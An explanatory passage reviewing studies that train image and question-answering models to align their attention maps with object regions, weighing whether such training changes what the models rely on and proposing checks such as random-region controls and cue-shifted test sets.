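An image classifier produces no text to adapt, so a reward for overlap has to change its map. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train classifiers on outlines of the object. They compute a Grad-CAM map with values from 0 to 1 for each training image. If α is the map's average value inside the outline and β its average outside, the training loss is

loss = classification loss + λ(β − α)

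with λ set to 1. A flat map adds nothing to the loss, and the lowest possible value, −1, requires the highest value everywhere on the object and zero everywhere else. The loss therefore penalises a classifier that needs only the head of a dog. Hundal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that reliable decisions should use the whole object.

The experiments covered six networks and three image datasets (breast ultrasounds, pets and flowers). In all 18 combinations of network and dataset, the maps overlapped the object far more after training on the score than after ordinary training. The table shows some of the results on test images.

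| | IoU, ordinary | IoU, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ultrasound | 14.4 | 33.9 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-18, pets | 10.8 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| ViT, pets | 7.9 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| ViT, flowers | 5.6 | 80.8 | 88.6 | 93.8 |
| MaxViT, flowers | 1.8 | 71.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations, from an average of 85.6% to 88.8%, but the size of the gain was largely unrelated to the change in overlap (IoU). For example, the IoU of the vision transformer (ViT) on pets increased tenfold, but its accuracy fell. Hundal and colleagues also used the method to train agents in a video game. The maps improved, but the game scores did not rise significantly.

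To test faithfulness, they tracked the classifier's confidence while removing or inserting pixels in order of importance. They report an improvement of over 35% relative to classifiers trained on target regions derived from CLIP. Compared with ordinary training, the area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower for removal and 6.4% higher for insertion, both improvements.

Even these smaller gains may not mean that the classifier changed what it uses, because each classifier was tested with its own map. A CAMAL map covers the whole object, and removing the whole object would probably confuse any classifier. A fairer test would remove the same outlined pixels for both classifiers. If their confidence fell equally fast, CAMAL would have improved the map but left the classifier's reliance on the object about the same.

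The classifiers trained on CLIP's regions also raise doubts about why accuracy improved. Their maps had an IoU of only 2 to 13 with the object, in most cases lower than after ordinary training. Yet their average accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 88.7% for CAMAL in the same set of experiments. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from adding an extra loss term, even if its targets are poor.

### When random regions work as well

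Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) had already found a clear case of this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a question-answering network to be more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between the training and test sets. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set.

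Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. The network scored 40.1% without any of this training.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

They then dropped the regions and penalised the network for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. The network reached 48.9% accuracy. All these methods seem to work by weakening the patterns the network learned from the training answers. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but accuracy on other questions hardly changed. On a dataset where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

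Training on the relevant regions slightly improved the network's maps. With HINT, their rank correlation with human attention rose from 0.01 to 0.10. A paper could therefore have correctly reported that both alignment and accuracy improved, but wrongly concluded that the better alignment caused the better accuracy.

Later work found methods that do depend on which regions are used. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained a network to produce maps like the human ones, answer from the relevant regions alone, be unsure when it received only the other regions, and give those other regions no importance. On CLEVR-XAI questions with a shifted mix of answers, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random regions, it fell to 33.3%.

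The maps' agreement with the reference regions is a poor guide to this improvement. The rank correlation between the two was lower for the VisFIS network (0.23) than for the original network (0.29). Training only for agreement and correct answers raised the correlation to 0.37, but accuracy reached only 41.6%. Ying and colleagues also found that agreement with the reference region was associated with correct answers only where the map was faithful.

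*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) offers a reason why the earlier methods looked so weak. These networks receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses or misnames the relevant ones. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, only 30% of the training questions had all the needed information. Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and tested on questions where it was present. VisFIS then raised accuracy by 6.3 points on a test with a different mix of answers from the training data, compared with 0.9 points in the usual set-up. But they found no consistent benefit on a second dataset, whose questions refer less directly to objects. Their correction also needs detailed annotations that developers rarely have.

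### Targets from a vision-language model

Drawing reference regions for a whole training set is slow, so some researchers generate them with a model. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) use WeCLIP+, which turns a text prompt such as "digit" into a map of the image. They first train a small classifier only to match these maps, then train it to also classify digits while still matching them.

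Yang and colleagues' tests change the spurious cue, which makes them more informative than an overlap score. In one test, each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed at test time. Accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training and 64.9% after training with the maps. In the other, a grey patch at the edge of the image reveals the digit during training, and accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2% with the maps. A cue on the digit itself is harder to handle. An older method that penalises reliance on regions that people marked as irrelevant scored 99.0% with the grey patches but 0.1% with the colours. For the colour test, Yang and colleagues reduced their targets to the digits' outlines, but an outline still has a colour, which may be why accuracy was only 65%.

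In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) instead show GPT-4o an attribution map divided into clusters. GPT-4o judges which clusters are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and further training penalises the classifier's sensitivity to them. In one experiment, half of the healthy knee X-rays in the training set had a hospital tag, compared with 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In another, coloured bandages appeared almost only next to benign skin lesions. At test time, each cue was equally common in all classes.

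The supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* reports that accuracy for the worst combination of class and cue rose from 3% to 19% for knees and from 23% to 45% for skin lesions, while average accuracy stayed about the same. This is real progress, but both results are still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifiers still relied heavily on the cue.

The quality of the targets seems to matter. With GPT-4o-mini, which recognised only 42% of the clusters that contained a tag, the worst group gained 9 points. It gained 16 points with GPT-4o, which recognised 87%, and 20 points with GPT-5, which recognised all of them. However, the prompts told the models that tags and bandages were spurious, so these experiments don't show that the method can find a cue nobody suspects. Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science to compare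 maps from before and after training. They preferred the later maps in 86% of cases, which is evidence only of plausibility.

### Checks for a score used in training

A developer who rewards two heads should also score the heads that the reward leaves out. In Self-Saliency, the average for layer 22 includes the two rewarded heads. Their scores did not change, so the other 30 must have risen by about one percentage point on average. Similarly, a developer who trains a classifier on Grad-CAM should also score it with a different attribution method that does well on a similar model. Improvement on both maps is better evidence than improvement on the trained map alone, although both could still miss information that earlier layers have moved between patches.

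A model that writes its own reasoning should be compared with its earlier version on the same texts, as Berger and colleagues did. The comparison should also include a model that received the same training without the attention reward. Reporting the number and size of the objects each model mentions also helps, because a model can raise its score by not mentioning small ones.

**Random targets.** The developer can repeat the training with the wrong regions, as Shrestha and colleagues did. For CAMAL, a good choice would be the outline from another training image, which has the usual size and central position but doesn't match the object. If accuracy improves as much as with the right outlines, the gain does not come from better alignment. Shrestha and colleagues also advise reporting training accuracy, since a network that had learned to use the image should not get much worse on its training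 questions.

The most direct check is to test the model on images where the spurious cue is removed or reversed, because this measures the model's answers and needs no attention map. A bird classifier trained on outlines should get better at recognising woodpeckers over water. If its overlap score rises but its accuracy on those images does not, training has probably changed the map without reducing the model's reliance on water. This test requires knowing the cue, so Ying and colleagues tried measurements on ordinary images instead, using three measures of whether a network uses the right regions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted ones, and adding the three measures did not improve the prediction.
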